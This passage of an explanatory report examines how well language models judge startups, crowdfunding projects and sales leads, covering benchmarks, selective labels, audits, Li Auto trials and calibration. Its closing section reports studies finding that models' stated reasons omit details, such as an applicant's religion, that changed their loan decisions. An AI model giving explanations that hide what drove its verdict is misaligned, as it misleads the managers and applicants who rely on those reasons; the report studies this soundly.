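A project can also attract more money than another and still fail. An app for checking animal-welfare grades attracted $13,172 towards a goal of $25,000, while a 3D-printing project attracted $12,869 towards a goal of $10,000. The app ranks higher in the study, but Kickstarter collects pledges only when a project reaches its goal, so the app's creators would have received nothing.

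Comparisons do have an advantage over separate verdicts. A model that rates every venture too favourably must still pick the better of two, so its general leniency can't affect the order. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) found a similar benefit when language models rated people's work. When the models rated one person at a time without a clear standard, their ratings were lenient and bunched around the middle of the scale, like those of human raters. When they rated several people together, their ratings were more spread out and more accurate.

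Without the system's extra checks, the model in *DealsFlow* scored successful investments higher on average than failed ones, but it scored the failures too generously. Investments that later more than doubled in value averaged 79.8 out of 100, while those that the fund eventually wrote off averaged 67.5. A fund that treated 60 as a pass would have approved many companies that lost everything.

The full system added a second call to the model, which could lower a score but not raise it, and a cap on scores for claims without outside support. The average score fell to 62.7 for the write-offs and 77.2 for the successes, and the rank correlation with the investments' value rose from 0.38 to 0.45. The write-offs lost more points than the successes, so the checks did more than lower every score by the same amount. Most of the improvement came from the second call. But that call used the same undated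 evidence, so it may have been better at finding fault with companies that had already failed. Tang and Carson didn't test whether any second opinion would have worked as well.

Asking AI models for several evaluations can make their verdicts more consistent. In *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) had AI models evaluate 60 business models written by AI and 60 from a competition, then compared their rankings with those of human experts. The AI models' evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but rankings that combined many evaluations tended to resemble the experts'.

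This may seem to conflict with the Kickstarter study, where running the whole tournament ten times made almost no difference on average for four models. But each tournament already combined 58 comparisons for every project. Repeating a question removes random variation between answers, and leaves any mistake that the model makes every time. Csaszar and colleagues give a formula for how much information *n* runs contain when the correlation between them is *r*:

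effective number of runs = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*]

With ten runs and a correlation of 0.9, the result is about 1.1, so nine of the ten runs add next to nothing.

A sales team that has time for only the best 20 of 100 leads can use comparisons directly. Comparing every pair in both orders would take 9,900 questions for 100 leads and 999,000 for 1,000, so a large company would have to compare leads in small groups. To decide whether the twentieth lead is worth pursuing, the team still needs to know the chance of a sale and the cost of pursuing it.

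### Picking founders from thousands of profiles

In VCBench, the model considers one anonymous profile at a time, instead of comparing several, and predicts whether the founder's company will become a major success. Success means a sale or stock-market listing worth more than $500 million, or more than $500 million in funding. Chen and colleagues count a company as a failure if it raised between $100,000 and $4 million at the start and then achieved nothing comparable within eight years. A company that sold for $100 million seems to fit neither group, and leaving out such intermediate cases probably makes the task easier.

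Major successes are rare. Chen and colleagues report that 1.9% of startups across the market achieve one, compared with 3.2% of those backed by the startup programme Y Combinator (1.7 times the market rate) and 5.6% of those backed by leading venture capital firms (2.9 times). The share is higher in the dataset, where 9% of founders are successes, because the researchers wanted enough of them for reliable statistics.

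That difference greatly affects precision, the share of a model's picks that succeed. GPT-5 had a precision of 53.7% and found 4.3% of the successes. Out of 9,000 founders, that means about 65 picks, 35 of them right. If only 1.9% of the founders had succeeded, there would have been 171 successes instead of 810. If GPT-5 still found the same share of successes and wrongly picked the same share of failures, it would have picked about 7 founders who succeeded and 32 who didn't, for a precision of 18.5%.

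The table shows this calculation for six of the nine models. The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from averages over six groups of founders.

| Model | Precision in the dataset | Recall | Founders picked | Precision if 1.9% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 4.3% | 0.7% | 18.5% |
| o3 | 42.4% | 7.0% | 1.5% | 13% |
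| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% | 5% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.2% | 59.0% | 31% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 69.1% | 49% | 2.7% |

On the same task, one model picked almost no founders and another picked nearly half. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished successes from failures about equally well (*d′* of about 0.8 each), but Gemini picked six times as many founders.

High precision can therefore give a misleading impression. A later paper by some of the same researchers, Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, gives GPT-5 a precision of 59.0% and an *F*0.5 of 16.2% on a set of 4,500 founders. *F*0.5 combines precision and recall but gives more weight to precision:

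*F*0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

These figures are consistent only if recall is about 4.2%. GPT-5 would then have picked about 29 founders, 17 of them correctly, and missed the other 388 successes. Its picks were usually right because it made so few. Neither paper explains why the precision differs from the original 53.7%, but recall is about 4% in both.

Whether such a cautious model is useful depends on how many opportunities a company can take. A fund with money for 20 investments doesn't need a list of 400. But a few companies often produce most of a fund's returns, so missing one of them could be very expensive. In the portfolio that Tang and Carson studied, ten of the 196 investments that still had any value made up half of the portfolio's total value. For the seller with 50 buyers among 1,000 leads, a model with 59% precision and 4% recall would find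 two buyers, and the seller would earn about $35,000. With the earlier model, the seller earned $262,500 despite its 10.6% precision, because it found 45 buyers.

Chen and colleagues conclude that several models outperform leading investors. At the real success rate, GPT-4o's 7.4% would be higher than the leading firms' 5.6%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's 3.9% would be lower. Investors can back only the companies that come to them and accept their money, whereas the models could pick anyone in the dataset. The models also judged founders from 2010 to 2018, whose outcomes were mostly public before the models' training ended. Anonymising the profiles makes the models less likely to recognise these founders, but VCBench still tests them on past cases.

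A simple rule does well here too. In their later paper, Mahesh and colleagues had a model write screening rules as program code. One rule selects founders who have already sold a company or taken one public. The 3.16% of founders it selects succeed 3.05 times as often as average. That works out to a precision of about 27% and a recall of nearly 10%, roughly the same as GPT-4o-mini's 29.5% and 10.1%. A company should check whether a simple rule performs as well as a model before paying for the model's judgement.

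Models may do worse still when a profile contains only numbers. *PHBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict which startups will raise a Series A, usually the first large round of investment, from anonymous figures about their launches on the website Product Hunt. Three Gemini models ranked a funded startup above an unfunded one 70% to 73% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a basic statistical model trained on earlier launches. The Gemini models weren't overoptimistic, since they rarely gave any startup more than a 50% chance.

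### Agreement with experts

Comparing a model with experts is quicker than waiting for outcomes. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar and colleagues cite a 52% correlation between a model's and venture capitalists' ratings of startup pitches, from Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024). Doshi and colleagues also used experts' rankings as their standard. Neither result shows that the models were right, because the experts may have been wrong in the same way.

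A model can agree perfectly with an expert and still be poor at predicting success. If a model had exactly copied the ranking of the weakest Kickstarter investor, its ranking would have had a correlation of 0.04 with the money raised. The investors didn't agree closely with each other either, so how good a model looked would have depended on which investor it was compared with.

Agreement with experts is still useful when the goal is to reproduce their judgement, as when a company wants a model to apply its policy the way its best manager does. Measuring agreement repeatedly can also reveal inconsistency, since a model that ranks the same plans differently each time can't match the experts' ranking every time. But if a company's sales representatives approve too many leads, a model that agrees with them will also approve too many.

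### From ventures to sales leads

The Kickstarter result is the best evidence that language models can predict commercial outcomes that aren't in their training data, but crowdfunding suits them. Thousands of strangers decide whether to back a project after reading a public description, and the training data includes a great deal of text about which products people like. A business sale often depends on one customer and on facts that few people know, such as whether the finance director has approved the money or when a contract with a competitor ends. Those facts aren't in any training text, and they may not be in the customer's enquiry.

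A model's general knowledge could still help a salesperson judge which types of customer are likely to buy. It may rate hospitals above schools as prospects for a certain kind of software because hospitals buy it more often, just as the Kickstarter models seem to have rated gadgets above apps because gadgets raise more money. But choosing among twenty hospitals that look alike on paper requires information from the salesperson's calls and the company's records.

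Sales also differ from crowdfunding in that the person who sees the prediction can affect the outcome. A sales representative who sees a high score may work harder on that lead and make the prediction come true, whereas the predictions about Kickstarter projects had no effect on the projects. Csaszar and colleagues say their study doesn't cover outcomes that depend partly on a firm's own actions.

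A seller can run a prospective test much more easily than a venture fund can, because most leads buy or drop out within months. The company would save each lead's record as it stood when the model scored it, along with the score, the model's version and its instructions, and hide the scores from the sales team until the outcomes were known. At the same time, it should record how the representatives rank the leads and how a simple rule would rank them, such as putting customers from the best-selling industry first. The company still wouldn't learn whether leads that nobody pursued would have bought, so it would need to pursue some that the model ranked low.

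## What can a company learn from its own past deals?

A prospective test takes months, but most companies already have years of old leads in their CRM records that they can replay through a model. For each lead, the company reconstructs what it knew on the day it decided whether to pursue it, asks the model for a verdict, and compares the verdict with what happened. Private sales records are much less likely to be in a general model's training data than the histories of well-known startups. But a replay can still mislead, because the company's own decisions shaped the records.

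### What a replay can measure

Suppose a seller received 1,000 leads last year, pursued 400 and dropped 600 without a call. Of the 400 it pursued, 40 bought. As before, pursuing a lead costs $1,500 and a sale earns $20,000. The seller replays all 1,000 leads and gets these results.

| What the staff did | Model approves | Model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Pursued (400 leads) | 250 leads, 36 bought | 150 leads, 4 bought |
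| Dropped (600 leads) | 150 leads, outcomes unknown | 450 leads, outcomes unknown |

The seller would have saved $225,000 by skipping the 150 pursued leads that the model rejected, but it would have lost four sales worth $80,000.

The company cannot know whether the dropped leads would have bought. The model approved 400 leads, including 150 that were dropped, so its precision could be anything from 9%, if none of those 150 would have bought, to 46.5%, if all of them would have. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting this problem as a consultant to a company that made small loans. He could check whether the borrower had repaid when the model rejected a loan that the loan officers had approved, but not when it approved one they had rejected, because that loan was never made.

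Replaying past deals is a seriously limited way to test for uncritical approval. An overly lenient model differs from the staff mainly by approving leads that they dropped, and a replay can't show whether those approvals were wrong.

### Leads that nobody pursued

Researchers call this gap in the data selective labels. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, which discusses judges' decisions about bail. The court finds out whether a defendant would return for the hearing only if the judge releases the defendant.

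If a company counts every dropped lead as a customer who wouldn't have bought, it will mark the model wrong whenever the model approves a lead that the staff dropped, even if the approval was right. A model that copies the staff's mistakes will then score higher than one that corrects them.

Another approach is to estimate the missing outcomes from similar leads that the staff did pursue. But two leads can look identical in the records even though a representative dropped one for an unrecorded reason, such as the caller being a student writing an essay. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* warns that ignoring such reasons leads to misleading evaluations. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, found that filling in outcomes for rejected loan applicants had only modest potential to improve a lender's scoring model.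 They had more success correcting the estimate of how well the model worked. Using the corrected estimate to decide how many applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%.

Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction, which relies on some people being more lenient than others. Suppose two sales representatives each receive 100 similar leads, and Ana pursues 70 while Ben pursues 50. The company takes Ana's 70 leads, removes the 20 that the model rates lowest, and counts the buyers among the remaining 50. It knows all their outcomes because Ana pursued them. If those 50 contain more buyers than Ben's 50, the model has apparently chosen better than Ben.

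Contraction is harder to apply to sales than to bail. Ana may be a better salesperson than Ben, and a manager may have given her the more promising leads. The method also can't test a model that is more lenient than Ana. If every representative drops a certain kind of lead, such as enquiries from very small firms, the records contain no outcomes for it. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that standard statistical corrections assume every case had some chance of selection, which is rarely reasonable when people choose the cases.

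### An audit of sixty rejected leads

The reliable way to learn about dropped leads is to pursue some of them. Suppose the seller picks 60 of the 600 at random and gives them the same attention as any other lead, and three of them buy. That 5% rate suggests the staff missed about 30 sales among the 600.

With only three buyers, the estimate is rough. A common way to calculate its 95% range is the Wilson interval:

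range = [*p* + *z*² ÷ 2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*)

Here *p* is the share who bought (0.05), *n* is the number of leads in the audit (60), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% range. The result is 1.7% to 13.7%, or roughly 10 to 82 missed sales. A replay could not have produced even this rough estimate, because the company's records would look the same whether the dropped leads contained no buyers or 600.

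The audit costs $90,000 and the three sales bring in $60,000, so the seller pays a net $30,000 for the information. If the seller repeated the audit on four yearly batches of leads and the rate stayed at 5%, the range would narrow to about 17 to 51 missed sales a year, at a total net cost of $120,000.

On these figures, the staff were right to drop the 600 leads, even though 30 would have bought. Pursuing them all would have cost $900,000 and earned $600,000. The break-even purchase rate is 7.5%, which is above the dropped leads' 5% and below the 10% for the leads the staff pursued. However, the range for the dropped leads extends above 7.5%, so the seller can't yet be sure.

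The missed sales are worth pursuing only if someone can find them among the 600. The same 60 leads give some evidence about whether the model can help find them. The model had approved a quarter of the dropped leads, so about 15 of the 60 should be ones it approved. If all three buyers were among those 15, the model would look useful, because this would happen only about once in 75 audits with a model that had no skill. The purchase rate among the 15 would be 20%, with a range of 7% to 45%, which almost clears the break-even rate. A seller who mainly wants to test the model could audit more of the dropped leads that the model approved, then weight the results to restore the original proportions.

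Lenders have run audits of this kind. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) uses data from Kreditech, a German lender that granted 1,967 loans without scoring the applicants. These borrowers defaulted 1.7 times as often as those the lender had accepted in the usual way. The lender had accepted about 69% of its other applicants, so if the 1,967 were a similar mix, those it would normally have rejected defaulted roughly three times as often as those it would have accepted. An audit can also show, as here, that the existing decisions were sound.

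The representatives shouldn't know which leads are part of the audit. If they know that a colleague has already dropped a lead, they may give up after one unanswered call, and the audit will find too few buyers.

### When effort follows the score

Whether a customer buys depends partly on what the seller does. Suppose a company's old scoring system gave high scores to a random half of its leads, and its representatives called those leads five times and the others once. If five calls win 8% of leads and one call wins 3%, the high-scoring leads will have bought nearly three times as often. Replaying these deals to test new models would then favour any model that happened to agree with the old scores.

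*SalesLoop* (Zhang, 2026) describes a version of this problem at the carmaker Li Auto. Past sales there reflect both how much customers wanted a car and how hard sales specialists worked on them. A model trained on those sales can therefore score better on past data by favouring customers who readily answer the phone but don't much want a car. According to Zhang, models that did well on past data often did worse in use.

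Zhang's remedy is to retrain the model every month on what happened to the leads it ranked. Leads that don't buy earn no reward, and the reward for a buyer is:

reward = [1 ÷ log₂(rank + 1)] × [1 − (days until purchase ÷ 30)]

Leaving aside the time to purchase, the model earns a reward of 1 for a buyer it ranked first and 0.1 for a buyer it ranked 1,000th. Zhang reasons that the model prioritised the first buyer correctly and nearly missed the second. But this also means that the model gets the weakest signal from the buyers it overlooked. And because specialists concentrate on the leads at the top, each month's sales still reflect both the customers' interest and the specialists' effort.

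A company can separate the two by hiding the scores for a random group of leads, or by giving a random selection of low-scoring leads the attention that high-scoring ones receive. Comparing leads that received the same number of calls is less reliable, because representatives call more often when a customer sounds keen, and the records may not show how keen the customer sounded.

Even a score that correctly predicts purchases can lead salespeople to call the wrong customers. *A Causal Approach for Business Optimization* (2022) notes that lead scoring may send them after "sure things", who would have bought without a call, or "sleeping dogs", who are less likely to buy if called. If a customer is 90% likely to buy with or without a call, the call adds nothing. If a call raises another customer's chance of buying a $20,000 product from 5% to 15%, it adds $2,000 in sales on average, but a ranking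 by chance of purchase would put this customer far below the first.

### Notes written after the decision

A CRM record changes as a deal progresses. When a company tests a model on an old lead, the record may mention a revised invoice, a delivery address or a meeting with the customer's lawyers. The model can infer from these entries that the customer bought, and its verdict will look like an excellent prediction. Less obvious clues can have the same effect, such as a budget field that was empty on the day of the decision but that the customer's answer filled three weeks later.

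When a company tests a model on past deals, it should give the model only what the record contained on the day of the decision. For old leads, this means keeping dated emails and call transcripts up to that day and leaving out any field whose history it can't reconstruct. For new leads, it can save a copy of each record when someone makes the decision. It can also rerun the test without anything from the week before each decision. If accuracy falls sharply, it should check whether some of the removed entries have the wrong date.

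A company that trains its own model has to separate the training leads from the test leads by date as well. In *asLLR*, a study of lead ranking at Li Auto, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain that splitting old leads at random isn't good enough because some events affect many customers at once. If there was a promotion in March, for example, training a model on half of March's leads would give it information about the other half. Sun and colleagues put all of their training leads before all of their test leads, and left a gap between the two periods as long as the time they allowed for a purchase, so that no training outcome fell within the test period.

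### The salesperson's account of a loss

Many companies record why they lost a deal, but those reasons may be a poor test of whether a model correctly predicts which BANT factors will fail. The representative who lost the deal usually chooses the reason, and "no budget" is easier to write than "I took nine days to reply". If a model's predictions match the recorded reasons, it may only have learned how salespeople explain their losses.

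*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that extra information can make this kind of error worse. Its main example is arrest records, which courts use as a stand-in for crimes. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer crimes, because police there catch a larger share of offenders. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, a model given the address will correctly predict more future arrests for that person but wrongly predict more future crime.

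The same could happen with sales records. Suppose two customers each have one past deal marked "lost on price", but one dealt with a representative who blames price for nearly every loss. That customer's record is weaker evidence of a tight budget. But a model that is given the representative's name will predict that the customer's next loss is also likely to be labelled "price", and may rate the customer as short of money.

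A company can avoid much of this by testing the model against events that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as a signed contract or a payment. If the company needs to know why customers left, someone other than the sales representative should ask a random sample of them. No one appears to have published a measurement of how often the reasons salespeople record are wrong.

### What the Li Auto trials found

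The most detailed published evidence on language models that learn from a company's own leads comes from Li Auto, where Sun and colleagues trained a model on about 300,000 leads and tested it on 40,000 later ones. Their main measure was AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen buyer above a randomly chosen non-buyer. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and ranking every buyer above every non-buyer gives 1.

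The researchers report an AUC of 0.8127 for the new model, which is 0.0231 above an older method. However, the new model's figure leaves out the roughly 15% of leads that had no record of a conversation, while the older method's figure includes them. Across all leads, the new model scores 0.8081 and the best older one 0.7917, a difference of 0.0164. This means the new model ranks the buyer above the non-buyer in about 16 more of every 1,000 pairs. When the researchers gave the older model a numerical summary of the conversations, produced by the new one, the difference shrank to about 0.01. Like other measures of ranking, AUC doesn't show whether a model approves too many leads.

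The researchers then ran an A/B test. They divided the sales specialists in one province into two groups with similar past results. One group worked from the new ranking and the other from a conventional one. After almost five months, the group using the new ranking had converted about 9.5% more leads.

The 132-day trial described earlier, which Zhang and colleagues reported in June 2026, looks very similar. It also compared two groups of specialists in one province and found a 9.5% improvement. Five researchers worked on both papers, and the later paper also calls its trial a five-month test. Neither paper says whether this was the same trial, and each attributes the improvement to its own model. Until Li Auto clarifies this, it would be safer to count them as one result. If there were two trials, the later model didn't lead to a larger gain in sales, even though it was much more precise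 at the top of the list on past data.

Both studies assigned salespeople, not leads, to groups. Zhang and colleagues balanced the groups by sales ability, recent orders and, less strictly, the number of leads followed up. But neither paper says the assignment was random, so the groups could have differed in other ways. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a difference in results this large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times. But they don't give the number of specialists or say whether the calculation compared specialists, leads or days. If it treated thousands of leads handled by a few specialists as independent, it would make the result look more certain than it was.

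Zhang's *SalesLoop* paper reports a larger trial, with 280 specialists and 16.5 million leads in two provinces over 160 days. Sales rose by 4.7% in one province and 8.7% in the other. The smaller gain is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.047), while the evidence for the larger one is much stronger (*p* = 0.002). Zhang also reports that high-interest leads that the model brought forward converted at 2.3 times the specialists' usual rate. By Zhang's own argument about effort, this is weaker evidence, because the extra attention may have helped those leads convert.

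All of these researchers evaluated their own employer's system, and nobody appears to have repeated the work independently. Even so, gains of about 5% to 10% are believable. At the company's recent order rate of 1.33%, a 9.5% improvement would mean about 13 extra orders per 10,000 leads.

The results provide little evidence about how a general chatbot would perform. The 300,000 training leads in the 2025 study included over 4,000 buyers, and a seller with 40 sales a year would need more than a century to collect as many. As Sun and colleagues added training leads, performance rose and then fell. They suspect that errors in the automatic call transcripts partly caused the decline. Performance also fell when they gave the model very long transcripts, and summarising the calls recovered some of the loss.

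### What a trial adds

A randomised trial can reveal missed sales without anyone pursuing every lead. Suppose a seller randomly divides its representatives and 2,000 leads into two groups, and only one group sees the model's verdicts. Each group pursues 400 of its 1,000 leads. The group with the model makes 60 sales and the other makes 40. Nobody knows how many potential buyers there were in total, but both groups should have started with about the same number, so the group without the model probably missed about 20 more. D'Amour explains a proof by Ben-Michael and colleagues that such a trial can measure the difference between two groups' errors despite the missing outcomes.

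The proof assumes that a customer's response depends only on whether the seller pursues the lead, not on how the seller reached that decision. A representative who sees a high score may try harder, so some of the 20 extra sales could be due to effort rather than better choices. The company still learns how using the model affected its sales, but it can't tell how much of the gain came from the model's judgement.

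The result also depends on whether the company randomises leads or salespeople. If each salesperson has some leads with scores and some without, they may take time from the unscored leads to work on the scored ones, which makes the model look better than it is. Randomising salespeople avoids this, but there are fewer of them and they differ widely in ability. Even then, if the two groups compete for the same customers, one group may gain sales by taking them from the other.

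Trials of lead and account scoring began before language models. Jena, Yang and Tan (2023) report in *Unlocking Sales Growth* that a conventional machine-learning system at LinkedIn, their employer, increased renewal bookings by 8.08% in an A/B test. The system predicted which existing customers would spend more or less, and gave salespeople reasons for each prediction. LinkedIn's salespeople must handle every account that comes up for renewal, so they see an outcome for each one. Selective labels are therefore much less of a problem for renewals than for new leads.

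A later LinkedIn system appears far more successful, but the evidence is weaker. *Causal Predictive Optimization and Generation for Business AI* (2025) reports a 59.96% improvement on its main measure. LinkedIn found a randomised trial too difficult, so the researchers compared sales representatives in North America, who had the system's recommendations, with those elsewhere, who didn't. They measured how each group's results changed between the six months before the launch and the six months after, then subtracted one change from the other. If demand had grown faster in North America for some other reason, the estimate of the system's effect would have included that extra growth.

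The choice of measure can also affect the result. *VALOR* (2026) describes a four-month randomised trial of two scoring models at a cloud-computing provider. The researchers tracked how many accounts became qualified sales opportunities, and how each account's annualised revenue changed between the 90 days before a salesperson took it on and the 90 days after. The count of opportunities is available sooner, but a salesperson who trusts the model may be quicker to call an account qualified. The revenue figures can show whether those accounts spent more.

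## Do a model's stated confidence and reasons show when to trust it?

Replays and trials show how good a model's verdicts are on average, but a sales manager also wants to know whether to trust a particular verdict. The manager can ask the model how confident it is and what its reasons are, and can repeat the question to see whether the answer changes, but the responses can look reassuring even when the verdict is wrong.

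### What an 80% chance should mean

A model is well calibrated if the events it gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, is the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome, with a sale counted as 1 and no sale as 0:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

Suppose a model gives each of 100 leads an 80% chance of buying, and 30 buy. Each buyer adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each non-buyer adds 0.8² = 0.64, so the model's Brier score is (30 × 0.04 + 70 × 0.64) ÷ 100 = 0.46. Lower scores are better. Forecasting 30% for every lead would score 0.21, and forecasting 50% for every lead scores 0.25 however many buy.

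Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, use a standard way to split the score into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + variation in the outcomes

In the example, the calibration error is (0.8 − 0.3)² = 0.25. Discrimination is zero because the model gave every lead the same forecast. The outcomes contribute 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, bringing the total to 0.46.

When few leads buy, a forecast can get a low Brier score without distinguishing likely buyers from other leads. For example, if 50 of 1,000 leads buy, forecasting a 5% chance for every lead scores 0.0475. A company should therefore compare a model's score with the score from forecasting the company's own base rate for every lead.

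### How well calibrated are current models?

Nobody appears to have published a calibration test of a general language model on sales leads. Li Auto's ranking model has separate outputs for the chance of a sale and for ranking, but Zhang and colleagues report only how well it ranks. The closest evidence comes from questions about public events.

Li and colleagues gave six models 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, with no other information. On the questions that resolved after mid-2025, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, slightly better than the base rate's score of about 0.216 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than the older Opus 4.1. Three of the four models had training cutoffs after mid-2025, so they may have known some of the outcomes. Only 14 of the questions were about finance.

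Overconfidence is common in such tests. Li and colleagues cite *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which tested leading models on 300 questions from another prediction market, Kalshi. The models were overconfident and mostly did worse than the base rate. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a multiple-choice test of 15 models, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

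But models can also give probabilities that are too low. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, asked models to judge 6,000 biology hypotheses, half of them true. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.277 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.288, both worse than if they had answered 50% every time, mainly because their probabilities were too low. Most of the researchers work for Edison Scientific, and the paper promotes a model they trained. A company can't assume that subtracting a fixed amount from every forecast will correct it, because whether a model's probabilities are too high or too low depends on the subject.

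Badly calibrated forecasts can still rank cases usefully. Claude Opus 5 rated a true hypothesis above a false one about 75% of the time. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model forecast its own success on unsolved maths problems. It was very overconfident, but about 71% of the time it gave a problem it went on to solve a higher chance than one it failed to solve. If the same holds for sales, a lead rated 80% is probably a better prospect than one rated 40%, even if neither number is close to the real chance of a sale.

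### Correcting the percentages

A company can correct a model's percentages with its own past outcomes. A common method, Platt scaling, works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

corrected log-odds = *a* × stated log-odds + *b*

The company chooses *a* and *b* to fit leads whose outcomes it knows. In an earlier example, a model that ignored the base rate gave a promising lead a 69% chance of buying when the real chance was 10.6%. Setting *a* to 1 and *b* to −2.94, the log-odds of the 5% base rate, turns 69% into 10.6% and 50% into 5%. The order of the leads stays the same, but fewer of them exceed the 7.5% break-even threshold.

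Igoe and colleagues fitted this correction on half of their cases in each field, applied it to the other half, and then swapped the halves. Claude Opus 5's score improved from 0.277 to 0.200 and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 0.288 to 0.206, with almost no change in how well they ranked hypotheses. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar benefit on prediction-market questions, where Claude Sonnet 4's score improved from 0.146 to 0.129.

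Corrections don't always transfer to new questions. When Dai and colleagues fitted one for the model Qwen3-32B on questions from two forecasting sites and applied it to Kalshi questions, the score worsened from 0.238 to 0.251. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a correction with a fixed value of *a* from earlier research worsened the score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. A vendor that adjusts its model's percentages using other customers' sales could likewise make them less accurate for a new customer.

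The company therefore needs its own outcomes, which arrive slowly. Zhang notes that Li Auto's sales take 30 days or more to materialise, so a correction always reflects the market of at least a month ago. The outcomes also come only from leads that staff pursued, so the correction may be wrong for the kinds of leads they usually drop.

### Asking the same question again

Another way to gauge confidence is to ask the model the same question several times. If eight of ten runs approve a lead, agreement is 80%. Guesses should change more often between runs than well-grounded answers.

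Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested whether a model's answers are more likely to be correct when it gives the same answer repeatedly. The data came from 53 people on a graduate course, who asked OpenAI models each question 50 times. Answers tended to be correct more often when agreement was higher, on both science and maths questions, but the link was weak, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. The table shows the results for two models on multiple-choice science questions. The last column is calculated from Ding's other figures.

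| Model | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Majority answer correct on those | Majority answer correct on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 59% | 72% | About 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 52% | About 35% |

Each of the two models was usually wrong when its answers to the same question varied, so disagreement is a useful warning. Agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is right. GPT-4.1, the more consistent of the two, was wrong in 48% of its high-agreement answers. Newer models may do better, although in a small check on 48 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was still wrong on 36% of the questions where its answers mostly agreed. Dai and colleagues also found that variation between a model's forecasts tracked its errors better than its stated confidence did.

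Repeated runs can agree because the model makes the same mistake every time. Ding also shuffled the answer options on 48 questions, and GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer in every order for only 56% of them. A company would probably learn more by changing the order of the documents between runs than by sending the same prompt ten times.

### Asking another model

Suppose two models each approve 30% of bad leads. If their mistakes are independent, they will both approve only 9% of them, so their agreement is strong evidence. If they make the same mistakes, they will both approve 30%, and the second model adds nothing.

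*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures this overlap by pairing every run of one model with every run of another:

shared error rate = pairs with the same wrong answer ÷ pairs with at least one wrong answer

If a company asks two models about the five-unit order that fails on timeline, five times each, the first might wrongly approve it four times and the second three times, with their other answers correct. Pairing each answer from one model with each from the other gives 25 pairs, of which 12 contain two approvals and 2 contain two correct answers. The shared error rate is 12 of the 23 pairs with at least one error, or 52%. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so the company should ask which BANT factors fail.

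Models share many errors on questions with fixed answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Using models from different developers doesn't prevent shared errors. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both failed 15 of Ding's science questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as often as chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), whose data include a set of résumés, found that more accurate models tended to have more correlated errors.

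Different models' forecasts can also be wrong together. Across Li and colleagues' six models, the average correlation between errors on the later questions was 0.62. Sales leads add another reason to expect shared errors, because all the models read the same records and so lack the same information, such as a missing price list.

### What the written reasons leave out

A model's explanation can sound sensible but omit what changed its decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on loan, hiring and university applications. They made two versions of each application that differed in one detail, compared the decisions, and checked whether the model had cited that detail as a reason.

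One test varied a sentence about the applicant's religion in loan applications. Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the sentence changed the decision, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. In one pair of applications, it treated the applicant's debt as an insurmountable problem in one version and decided that good credit outweighed the same debt in the other. A loan manager reading either explanation would have seen an ordinary discussion of the applicant's finances.

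Arcuschin and colleagues were looking for influences that models didn't mention, and in many other combinations of model and detail, the model did cite the detail. Their results show that such omissions happen, but not how common they are in business decisions.

Whether a model's stated reasons reveal an influence also depends on where the influence comes from. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 openly available models information about a user's preferences on subjects such as politics and ethics. The information came either in the user's message or through a software tool, as it would when a model looks up emails or notes. The researchers then checked whether the visible reasoning, the working that some models write before they answer, stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user.

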